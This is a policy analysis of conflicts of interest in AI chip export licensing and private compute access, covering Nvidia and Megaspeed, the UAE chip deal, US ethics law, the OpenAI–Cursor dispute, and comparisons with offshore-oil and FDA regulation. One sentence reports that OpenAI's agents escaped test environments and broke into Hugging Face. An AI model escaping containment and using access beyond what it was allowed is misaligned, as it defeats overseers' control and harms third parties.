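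According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans, Teter testified that he learned in 2025 of a meeting where both Huangs, other Nvidia executives and a Megaspeed lawyer had discussed a Singaporean investigation. He understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and then to Kessler, who directed him to the relevant enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

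Members asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang. He answered that one "must consider the possibility". Mast said that Teter had not known about the relationship when he intervened, according to Khaleej Times' *Alleged Chinese spy sought job, contradicts CEO on key issues* (2026).

The enforcement officials appear to have handled the request properly. However, Kessler runs both licensing and enforcement at BIS, so a company that regularly speaks to him about licences has a direct route to the people investigating its customers. A supplier could have an innocent reason to ask, such as deciding whether to stop selling. Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, but Teter said he may not have told the manufacturers that build Nvidia's chips into servers and sell them in Southeast Asia.

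At the Senate hearing, Huang said nobody had ever raised red flags with him about Megaspeed. He also acknowledged, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

### The UAE chip agreement and World Liberty Financial

The Trump family's cryptocurrency business has raised a similar question about chips for the United Arab Emirates. In September 2025 the New York Times published *Anatomy of Two Giant Deals*, an investigation into two agreements made about two weeks apart that spring. In the first, MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, bought a stake in the crypto exchange Binance with $2 billion of a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, which the Trump family part-owns. In the second, the US government agreed to give the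 UAE access to several hundred thousand advanced AI chips a year, some of which were to go to G42, a technology company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42.

World Liberty's currency is a stablecoin, a token the issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At a 4% return, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year while the tokens remained in circulation.

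The Times found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and World Liberty denied that its business was connected to chip policy. The timing alone can't show whether the deals were linked, since the two governments had been discussing chips for months. Even without a bargain, the president had to judge how many chips the UAE could safely have while his family's company was receiving a large income from a firm chaired by the main Emirati beneficiary.

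### What US ethics law covers

The main US criminal law on conflicts of interest, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, forbids executive branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests. Particular matters include licence applications and rules aimed at a narrow group such as chip makers. The law also treats the financial interests of certain others, including a spouse or a prospective employer, as the employee's own.

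| Interest in Nvidia | Must the person stay out of an Nvidia licence decision under section 208? |
|---|---|
| A licensing officer owns a large block of shares | Yes, unless the officer sells them or gets a waiver |
| The officer's spouse or minor child owns the shares | Yes, on the same terms |
| The officer is negotiating for a job at Nvidia | Yes, on the same terms |
| The officer's adult child owns the shares | No, though a separate rule on impartiality may call for recusal |
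| The officer owns a diversified index fund that includes Nvidia | No |
| The president owns the shares | No |

The official who appointed an employee can waive the ban in writing if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's work. In 2025 the White House gave waivers to David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who helped negotiate the UAE agreement. Waivers let the government hire people who know the industry, but the administration that wants the adviser also decides whether the adviser's investments are likely to affect their work.

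Section 208 doesn't apply to the president, the vice president or members of Congress. Trump held between $13 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock as he pressed chip giant*. The White House says that outside institutions manage his portfolio to mirror stock indexes, and that neither he nor his family can influence the trades. If so, he couldn't have timed his purchases around chip decisions. But he'd still know from his disclosure forms that he owns Nvidia shares and would gain from a decision that raises their price.

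The evidence that Trump's trades were timed around policy decisions is weak. DeKleptocracy, an anti-corruption group, found that his accounts bought between $1 million and $5 million of Nvidia stock the day before his administration rescinded a Biden-era chip export rule in May 2025, according to Financial Express' *Trump bought up to $5 million in Nvidia shares*. The group counted about 2,100 trades in AI-related companies that year, of which 159 fell within three days of an important policy decision and another 208 within seven, together about 17% of the total. Five well-spaced decisions would put a fifth of the year within seven days of one, so randomly timed trades could easily produce that share.

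Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees BIS, is subject to section 208. In 2025 he transferred his stake in Cantor Fitzgerald, the Wall Street firm he used to run, to trusts for his adult children. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) asked the firm in a letter whether its Nvidia holdings had influenced Lutnick's reported refusal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive controlled US goods. They valued Cantor's 3.5 million Nvidia shares at more than $1.3 billion, which appears to be a mistake. Mint's *Jensen Huang spy scandal puts Howard Lutnick in focus* gives a value of $479 million at the end of 2024, or about $137 a share, which was close to the market price at the time.

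According to The Dispute Index's *Lutnick, Cantor Fitzgerald and Nvidia* (2026), the Commerce Department says Lutnick divested and followed his ethics agreement, and Cantor calls the claims inaccurate. Cantor has also said its reported Nvidia positions mostly reflect client transactions. Mint notes that no evidence shows family interests influenced Lutnick's decisions. Still, a transfer to adult children can satisfy section 208 while keeping the wealth in the family. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

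### The government as a shareholder

The government can also own part of a company that its export rules affect. In August 2025 it agreed to buy about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly using subsidies it had already promised the company. Intel makes AI chips that need export licences for China, as do its competitors Nvidia and AMD. The government received about 433 million shares, so each $1 rise in Intel's share price adds about $433 million to the value of its stake.

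The administration presented the stake as a fair return for taxpayers on money the government would otherwise have given away. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. These terms limit its control over Intel, but it still benefits if Intel succeeds, and BIS could help Intel by approving its exports or delaying a rival's.

A licence applicant can also raise the value of the government's stake in Intel. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and Intel's share price jumped. Nvidia had a commercial reason to invest, since the companies announced plans to develop chips together, but the deal also gave the government a large paper gain while Nvidia was seeking its permission to sell in China. A government stake in an AI developer would create a similar conflict, and a wider one if the same government tested that developer's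 models.

### What research on capture can and can't measure

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts before any of these cases occurred and counted how many mentioned each channel of industry influence. Fifteen described agenda-setting (steering what policymakers pay attention to), 13 described direct advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and nine information management (controlling what regulators learn). Seven mentioned the social status of industry figures, and seven mentioned the media.

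These counts show which channels experts worry about, but not how often each one changes a policy. A private channel may get few mentions because few people see it. The experts were also discussing AI regulation in general, where a company usually wants to influence a rule that applies to many firms. In licensing, a company can benefit from a decision about a single order.

A better test of capture in the H200 case would be to compare the conditions Kessler first proposed, the Chinese companies' edits and the conditions in the final licences. If the final conditions matched the edits, that would suggest influence. A researcher would then have to show that the changes harmed the public, since some might only have fixed a badly drafted clause.

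### Safeguards for discretionary licensing

BIS could make that comparison possible by publishing the buyer, the number of chips and the conditions of each licence, after a delay long enough to protect commercial plans. It could also invite public comment on draft conditions. The 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual duty to do so, but doesn't prevent it. If BIS had done so for the H200 conditions, AMD and independent security specialists could have commented alongside Alibaba. Some details, such as how officials detect smuggling, would have to stay secret, but standard conditions rarely need to.

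A contact log would record who spoke to licensing officials, when, and what drafts they exchanged. With such a log, Congress could have learned of Teter's calls within weeks. It would also reduce reliance on companies' own records. Huang testified that he regularly deletes his text messages, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, though he has now promised to preserve those with the president and senior officials. The log would be least reliable for the most important conversations, because officials could omit any they wanted to hide, and much of the contact here was between Huang and Trump.

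Recusal works for a licensing officer because a colleague can take over the file. It would work badly for a president, who has the final say over the executive branch and could still dismiss whoever decided in his place. Divestment suits a president better. Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, told CBS News that Congress should change the conflict-of-interest law, and that the new Congress might take this up in January. A law requiring presidents to move their money into diversified funds would address the Nvidia shares. It would affect World Liberty only if it also covered businesses owned by adult relatives, who might object because they never ran for office themselves.

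Congress can already request licensing records, but it has to know what to ask for. If it were automatically notified of large licences before they took effect, members could object while the chips were still in the United States. This depends on a majority being willing to challenge the president, which is less likely when his party controls the committees.

Review by several agencies makes it harder for a company to win approval by influencing one official. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy already review export licence applications with Commerce. But joint review didn't keep the Chinese companies out of the process, since several agencies were on the call where Teter presented their position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative's office had for months supported restricting Megaspeed, and that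 Commerce was responsible for acting. BIS added the company to its blacklist only in November 2026, after the scandal broke. Bessent may have wanted to shift blame to Lutnick, and his account is hard to check without a public record of each department's position. If agencies had to record their votes and reasons, Congress could see which of them had objected and who had overruled them.

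## Chip makers, cloud companies and model developers as licensors

An export licence lets Nvidia sell chips to a buyer but doesn't require it to. Nvidia decides which orders to fill first, a cloud company decides who may rent the chips it has bought, and a developer decides who may use the model it trained on them. Most of their contracts are confidential, and they can usually refuse a customer without giving a reason.

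A supplier can choose customers for profit without having a conflict of interest, but competition law limits how a dominant supplier may treat its customers, and governments increasingly expect suppliers to judge which customers are safe. When a company refuses a rival on safety grounds, the public has to trust that it would have refused anyone else in the same position.

### How Nvidia allocates scarce chips

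Nvidia sells more than half of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI data centres, and it has to ration them when it can't fill every order. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia acknowledged giving chips to the customers it thought would use them soonest. This policy is sensible because it reduces the time chips sit unused, but it also favours companies that already have finished data centres and leaves Nvidia to judge who is ready.

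Nvidia invests in some of the companies that want its chips, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If two cloud companies offered the same price for 10,000 chips, and Nvidia owned 7% of one of them, it would earn the same from either sale. But if the chips added $200 million to the buyer's value, Nvidia would gain another $14 million by selling to the company it part-owns.

The French competition authority has expressed concern about Nvidia's investments in AI-focused cloud companies, as Kirkwood notes. These investments can also increase competition, because a young cloud company with Nvidia's money can challenge Amazon, Microsoft and Google. To find out whether Nvidia favours the companies it part-owns, an investigator would have to compare how long they and similar customers wait for chips.

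In October 2026, the US Justice Department was asking about Nvidia's investments and sales practices, and whether the company had pressured customers, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that investigators have explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and its Groq processors. If it did, Nvidia was using the scarcity of its AI chips to sell other products. Nvidia declined to comment. The investigation began under President Biden and might never lead to a case, and none of its findings are public.

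### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face's website hosts more than three million open-weight models, which developers can download and run on their own hardware. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would carry models from every builder and support other companies' chips. He also said "Nvidia compute will not be required", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

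Nvidia could keep all of these promises and still benefit at its rivals' expense. For example, it could make sure new models run fastest on Nvidia chips on the day the models are released. Developers could still choose AMD chips, but they would have a reason to prefer Nvidia's. Rival chip makers also use Hugging Face to test and tune their hardware, so Nvidia might learn about their products early.

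NDTV reported that Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. It has announced that Huang has since resigned, and his successors may not feel bound by the promises he made in a blog post. Competition authorities could make those promises binding by making them conditions of approval. The conditions would have to cover performance as well as access, or Nvidia could still favour its own chips.

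### Cloud companies that invest in developers

Cloud companies have a similar interest in the developers that rent their computers. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to the FTC, the three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total in exchange for equity, a share of revenue, and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. All three also developed their own AI models.

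The developers also had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on that company's computers, the cloud company gets most of its money back as sales. The developer gets computing power it might not otherwise be able to afford, but would find it hard to leave the cloud company.

FTC staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers. They also warned that switching to another cloud could become more expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the cloud companies could see sensitive technical and business information. Microsoft, for instance, could learn things about OpenAI's models that would help it build competing models.

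The staff described risks and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Ferguson dissented in part and stressed AI's potential benefits for innovation and growth (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Trump made him the agency's chairman a few days later. In August 2025, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the study's significance as uncertain.

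Some of the ties have loosened since then. By August 2026 customers could use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity, although Amazon and Google are both Anthropic investors. The largest developers can evidently bargain with several suppliers, but a small developer that depends on one cloud company for both money and chips has much less room to bargain.

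Cloud companies also charge for moving data out. At $0.05 per gigabyte, a developer would pay $500,000 to move 10 petabytes. That bill would matter to a start-up but is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, so spending commitments probably do more than these fees to keep the largest developers with one cloud company. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2025 that the fees and technical obstacles discourage customers from switching. The EU's Data Act is due to ban switching charges in January 2027.

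### Suppliers that check customers for the government

Cloud companies are an obvious choice to check who uses large amounts of compute, because they already bill those customers. In 2023, Whittlestone and colleagues recommended identity checks for the largest customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks, as the National Law Review explained. A year later, Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

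A cloud company that also builds models could use these checks to its own advantage, by approving a suspicious customer that spends a lot of money or holding up a legitimate one that competes with its own models. Suppose Google had to report that a foreign rival had started a huge training run on Google's computers. Google can already see how much computing power the customer uses. The reporting rule would give it a reason to ask what the customer is training and why, months before the customer announces a product.

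In November 2026 BIS gave chip sellers a similar role. Under its new rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre rents large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines chips' speed with the precision of their arithmetic. About 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips would reach it.

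BIS expects the seller to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Nvidia therefore has to judge a cloud company's checks while standing to gain a sale if it approves them. It may also see the customer lists of cloud companies that compete with those it has invested in.

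So far, sellers seem to have become stricter than the law requires. The rule allows a data centre to serve Chinese companies below the threshold without a licence. Shortly before it came out, Nvidia was telling cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, a condition it never put in writing. It had also cut its list of approved buyers in Asia by more than half. These details come from *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026), which drew on a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. After the rule came out, companies that sell Nvidia's chips told specialised cloud providers to drop their Chinese customers altogether, according to *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* (Singh).

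Sellers are cautious because selling to the wrong company risks penalties and a scandal like the one over Megaspeed, while a seller that refuses a cloud company can often find another buyer. Singh reported that sellers were already looking for new buyers for chips that had been meant for data centres with Chinese customers. If demand weakened or the government stopped enforcing the rule, a seller would have more to gain from accepting poor checks.

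The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, because the cloud company doesn't ship anything to the customer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed Congress to extend its powers. The House has passed that bill, but the Senate hasn't.

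The BIS (2026) press release credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council and does not claim that BIS wrote it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a court struck the rule down, sellers could still impose the same conditions by contract.

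### OpenAI and Cursor

Model developers can cut off a customer faster than chip makers can, since they don't have to recover any hardware. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought two weeks earlier for $60 billion. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, which gave the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would not supply new models before then.

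OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. There was good evidence for this concern. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted in court that his AI company xAI used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. xAI is now part of SpaceX.

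OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop supplying Cursor. It sells its own coding tool, Codex, and a competitor, SpaceX, now owned Cursor. Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI division, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026).

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users would still be able to reach the models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Leaving these routes open seems odd if OpenAI's only concern was that SpaceX might collect its models' output, though OpenAI could watch individual accounts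 for misuse and close them one at a time.

OpenAI let the November deadline pass, then reversed its decision. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra, its most advanced model. The agreement strengthens protections on the use of the models and their output, but the companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

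The new protections may have solved the problem of trust. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* also repeats commercial explanations that TechCrunch offered as guesses. OpenAI might want the revenue before it lists on the stock market, and SpaceX might hope to rent data centres to OpenAI. If so, each company would control something the other needs, and a dispute over model access could be used as leverage in negotiations about compute. Without seeing the terms, nobody outside the two companies can tell how much safety influenced either decision.

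Anthropic did this before OpenAI. In June 2025, it restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to its Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later it cut off OpenAI, according to *Access Revoked* in the newsletter AI Central. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing AI systems. A clause like this protects a developer's investment from copying, but it also lets the developer decide which customers count as competitors.

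### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of cyber risk. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the version that most customers get refuses advanced cyber requests. Engadget reported that OpenAI had earlier slowed Astra's development after the company's AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into Hugging Face.

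The restriction makes full access valuable, because a security company that has it could find weaknesses and build defences before its competitors. OpenAI could favour companies that buy its other products, or keep the best abilities for its own security products. There is no public evidence that it has done either, but outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI assesses the danger, writes the conditions and picks the testers. It has similar power over outside auditors, who also need its permission to examine an unrestricted model.

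OpenAI has since widened access to Astra and plans to relax the cyber restrictions gradually for approved users. Its judgment of a customer can change quickly. In August it cited Astra's growing abilities as a reason to be strict with SpaceX, and in December it agreed to supply Astra to SpaceX's coding tool. If OpenAI published its conditions, an outsider could check whether SpaceX had met them. The deal doesn't show that the cyber restrictions are a pretext, since using Astra to write code is different from getting its full hacking abilities.

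### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Critics of licensing argue that it protects large companies, because much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose a licence to train models costs $5 million a year in lawyers, security staff and paperwork. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the licence. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend 25%, which could easily be more than its profit. The large developer might sincerely support the licence for safety reasons and still benefit if the start-up gives up.

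Supporters reply that the law can exempt small companies. If only training runs that cost more than $100 million need a licence, the start-up pays nothing, and a compliance cost of $5 million adds at most 5% to the cost of a licensed run. This answers most of the objection about cost, as long as the threshold rises as computing gets cheaper. If the law defines the threshold by the amount of computing and the price of computing halves every year, a run at the threshold would cost only $12.5 million after three years, and the same $5 million would add 40%.

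An exemption helps less with licensing delays. An established developer can sell its existing models while it waits six months for a licence, but a new competitor that has just raised enough money for its first large training run may have nothing to sell while it still has to pay its engineers.

Private suppliers also don't have to honor a legal exemption. If properly checking a customer costs a cloud company $20,000, it will check one that brings in $1 million of profit but may turn away one that brings in $10,000. In an extreme example, the chip sellers refused to supply any cloud company that had Chinese customers. They ignored the government's threshold because refusing was simpler and safer for them.

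Rules can also favour incumbents by nationality. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but largely exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, as Morrison Foerster notes. Microsoft could therefore expand a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor could. The exemption may be justified on security grounds, because BIS can supervise American companies more easily.

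Large companies don't support every such rule. Nvidia has warned its customers about the Remote Access Security Act, which could reduce its sales. Companies tend to object when a rule costs them business and to mind less when it mainly burdens a rival, so their support or opposition is weak evidence of whether the rule would make anyone safer.

### Safeguards for private licensing

A supplier could separate the staff who check customers from those who sell to them or build competing models. The checkers would not earn commission, and the sales and model teams would not see what customers disclosed. This would work fairly well against leaks, because a company can record who opened a file, but less well against pressure from senior executives, since both teams answer to the same chief executive. Nvidia's top lawyer, for example, asked officials about the Megaspeed investigation after executives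 wanted to know more.

A non-discrimination duty would require a dominant supplier to offer similar customers similar terms. Nvidia would then have to justify selling more chips to a company that it part-owns or that buys its networking equipment. Deciding which customers are similar would be hard, because Nvidia could say, often truthfully, that its favoured customer had a data centre ready. The duty also shouldn't force a developer to supply a company that has broken the developer's terms. OpenAI could have refused SpaceX under such a duty, but it would have had to treat other companies with the same record the same way.

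Published criteria would make both of these safeguards easier to enforce. Nvidia's 51% condition was not published, and accounts of it differ. Udinmwen says it concerned revenue, while Singh reports that Nvidia refused to supply companies that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese customers. Suppose a cloud company rents 45% of its chips to Chinese customers at twice the price that others pay. It would pass a test based on chips but fail one based on revenue, because about 62% of its revenue would come from Chinese customers. A company can't comply with a condition if it doesn't know which version applies. Publishing the condition would let some companies stay just below the limit, but the government's own thresholds have the same weakness.

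Appeals would help customers who depend on one supplier. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, which was probably enough time for an independent arbitrator to hear an appeal. If a customer appeared to be using a model for cyberattacks, the developer would need to suspend access immediately and let the customer appeal afterwards. The supplier would also have to give written reasons for the arbitrator to review. A start-up might still not appeal if it expected to need the same supplier's next model.

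A neutral body could check customers on behalf of all suppliers. It would verify who owns each customer, ask what the customer plans to train, and tell the cloud company only whether it may serve them. Google, for example, would not have to question a rival about its plans. A customer would go through one check instead of five, which would help small companies most. The body would need to charge the same fee whether it approved or refused a customer. It would also have to keep suppliers off its board, or it would resemble a professional licensing board whose members compete with the applicants.

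A neutral body would create a new danger, because one wrong decision could shut a company out of every cloud at once. It would also hold secrets that hackers would want. It couldn't replace the cloud companies completely, because only they can see how much computing power a customer uses. They could report that figure under an account number, which the neutral body could match to a name. The cloud company would still know who it was billing, but it would no longer have an official reason to ask what a competitor was building.

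## Fees and self-interest in other licensing regimes

Compute licensing is too new for anyone to have measured how conflicts of interest affect its decisions, but older licensing systems have decades of records. The US offshore oil regulator collected money from the companies it policed, much as the government now takes 25% of approved chip sales. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends on fees from drug makers that want quick decisions. Dentists on a state board used its authority against cheaper competitors. Boeing employees certified parts of the company's aircraft on the government's behalf, and chip sellers now check their own customers in a similar way.

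### Offshore oil: royalties and safety in one agency

From 1982 to 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, inspected their rigs and collected royalties, typically one-sixth or one-eighth of production. In fiscal 2007 the agency took in over $9 billion in royalties from oil and gas on land and at sea, according to *Oil and Gas Royalties* (2008), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. At a rate of one-eighth, closing a platform for a month of repairs would delay $10 million in royalties if it produced $80 million of oil a month. The royalties went to federal, state and tribal accounts and didn't pay the inspectors.

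The Interior Department created this conflict while trying to solve a different problem. The US Geological Survey used to collect the royalties, and in the early 1980s an independent panel accused it of losing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Interior Secretary James Watt set up MMS to collect them properly. Carrigan recounts in *Reform in Real Time* that most commentators then were less worried that the new agency combined leasing, revenue and safety than that it hadn't taken on even more functions.

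In April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. It killed 11 workers, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil spilled over three months. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. In January 2011 the commission reported that political demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for faster permits had often combined to push the Minerals Management Service (MMS) towards development at the expense of safety. It wrote that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

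The commission's best examples involve lobbying more than royalties. Under several administrations, MMS tried to require companies to manage all their offshore work, including contractors' work, under a documented safety system. The industry objected, and MMS adopted the rule only in September 2010, five months after the explosion. MMS also dropped a plan to collect more accident data after the White House budget office sided with the industry on the plan's cost. In both cases, MMS officials wanted the stricter rule.

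### What the inspector general found

The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Report of MMS Oil Marketing Group* (2008) examined a small MMS office in Colorado that took some royalties in oil instead of cash and then sold the oil. It found that 19 employees, about a third of the staff, accepted gifts from oil and gas companies between 2002 and 2006. Two of them did so on at least 135 occasions. Two employees had brief sexual relationships with company representatives and did not withdraw from work involving those companies. The gifts investigators documented for nine employees totaled less than $7,000. One employee described the office's goal as being "part of industry". Company representatives said that Energy Department officials, who dealt with the same industry, routinely turned down meals.

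The Interior Department Office of Inspector General (2008) separately investigated the programme's director, Gregory Smith, and found that a consultancy had paid him more than $30,000 to market its services to oil companies.

The office's contracts suggest that the companies got better terms, though perhaps not because of the gifts. In *Minerals Management Service Royalty-in-Kind Oil Sales Process* (2008), the inspector general examined 718 packages of oil the office awarded between 2001 and 2006. The office modified 121 of them, and only three of those changes favoured the government. The inspector general valued the rest at about $4.4 million, without analysing them in depth. That is small compared with the $1.7 billion of oil the office sold on the open market in fiscal 2007 alone. Department lawyers also found that the standard contract terms came from the industry and favoured it. Weak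 procedures and industry-supplied contract terms can lead to results like these even if no one accepts gifts.

The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) describes safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, who also accepted gifts of meals, hunting trips and entry to shooting contests before 2007. One wrote in an e-mail that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". In the summer of 2008, an inspector carried out four inspections of platforms run by Island Operating Company while negotiating for a job there, which he later took. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

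The inspector general worried most about how easily inspectors moved between government and industry. Many had known the people they inspected since childhood. The gifts largely stopped after MMS dismissed a supervisor in January 2007 for taking them, so ordinary discipline seems to have worked against gifts. But discipline couldn't end the friendships, and the agency needed to hire people who understood oil platforms.

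None of these findings shows that royalties weakened safety enforcement, because the Colorado staff sold oil and did no inspections, and the Louisiana inspectors did not collect royalties. The inspectors' conflicts of interest came from football tickets and jobs.

### Did splitting the agency work?

In May 2010, a month after the explosion, the Interior Department announced that it would split MMS into three. One bureau would lease the seabed, another would enforce safety and environmental rules, and an office would collect the revenue. The National Commission called the plan a significant improvement but thought it did too little to protect safety officials from pressure to raise production and revenue. The commission wanted an independent safety agency inside the department.

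Carrigan argues that the split was mostly symbolic. The revenue staff already worked in Colorado, far from the offshore staff near the Gulf, and the two groups had so little contact that it hurt royalty collection. The new leasing and safety bureaus kept the same computer system and New Orleans offices. Officials planning the separation identified 49 ways the bureaus depended on each other and worked to preserve them. One official said staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle a question.

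Carrigan also offers a different explanation, that MMS was weak because politicians and the public wanted more drilling. Excluding budget hearings, MMS staff testified at 77 congressional hearings from 1982 to 1995, and 22 of them dealt substantially with regulation. From 1996 to 2009, only one of 41 did. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many deepwater leases to encourage drilling. A government interested only in royalties would probably not have done that, although the law led to record lease sales, which also bring in money. If Carrigan is right, an agency with no revenue role would have faced much the same pressure.

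The spill record can't show whether a reform reduced the risk of disaster, because disasters are so rare that a decade without one is weak evidence. Offshore operations in federal waters spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years before 2010, less than a fortieth of what the Deepwater Horizon disaster released in three months.

The Trump administration has reversed half of the split by merging the leasing and safety bureaus. It said in April 2026 that the merger would speed up permits (AP, *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies*, 2026), and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order in July. Two days before he signed it, Democratic lawmakers asked for an investigation of the merger (Northey and Stevenson, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). Former investigators of the old agency warned that the merger could harm safety oversight (Stevenson,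 *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026).

Burgum's order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps revenue collection in a separate office specifically to avoid conflicts of interest. It justifies recombining leasing and safety on the grounds that company failures, not the structure of MMS, were the main root causes of the disaster. The National Commission did trace the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. But the order omits two of the Commission's other findings, that complacency had affected the government and that mixing duties had weakened MMS and made it easier to pressure.

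### Drug approval: fees that come with deadlines

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, the FDA has to judge whether it is safe and effective. In the 1980s these reviews often took more than two years because the agency was short of staff. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug makers fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on at least 90% of applications by fixed deadlines, now generally ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one. Industry fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

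The FDA charged more than $4 million in 2025 for a drug application with clinical data, and the company pays when it applies. The FDA keeps the fee even if it rejects the drug, so it gains much less from approving a particular drug than the government does from approving a chip sale. Companies also pay annual fees on drugs already on the market, but the law sets a target for the total collected, so an extra approval mostly spreads the same sum across more products.

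The industry has more influence over the system as a whole. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates the deadlines with drug companies before each renewal. The current law expires in September 2027. If the FDA missed its deadlines badly, companies might resist the next renewal, and without the fees the FDA would have to lay off many reviewers.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined when the FDA had approved new drugs since 1950. They found that after the 1992 law, approvals bunched up in the weeks before a review deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

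| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
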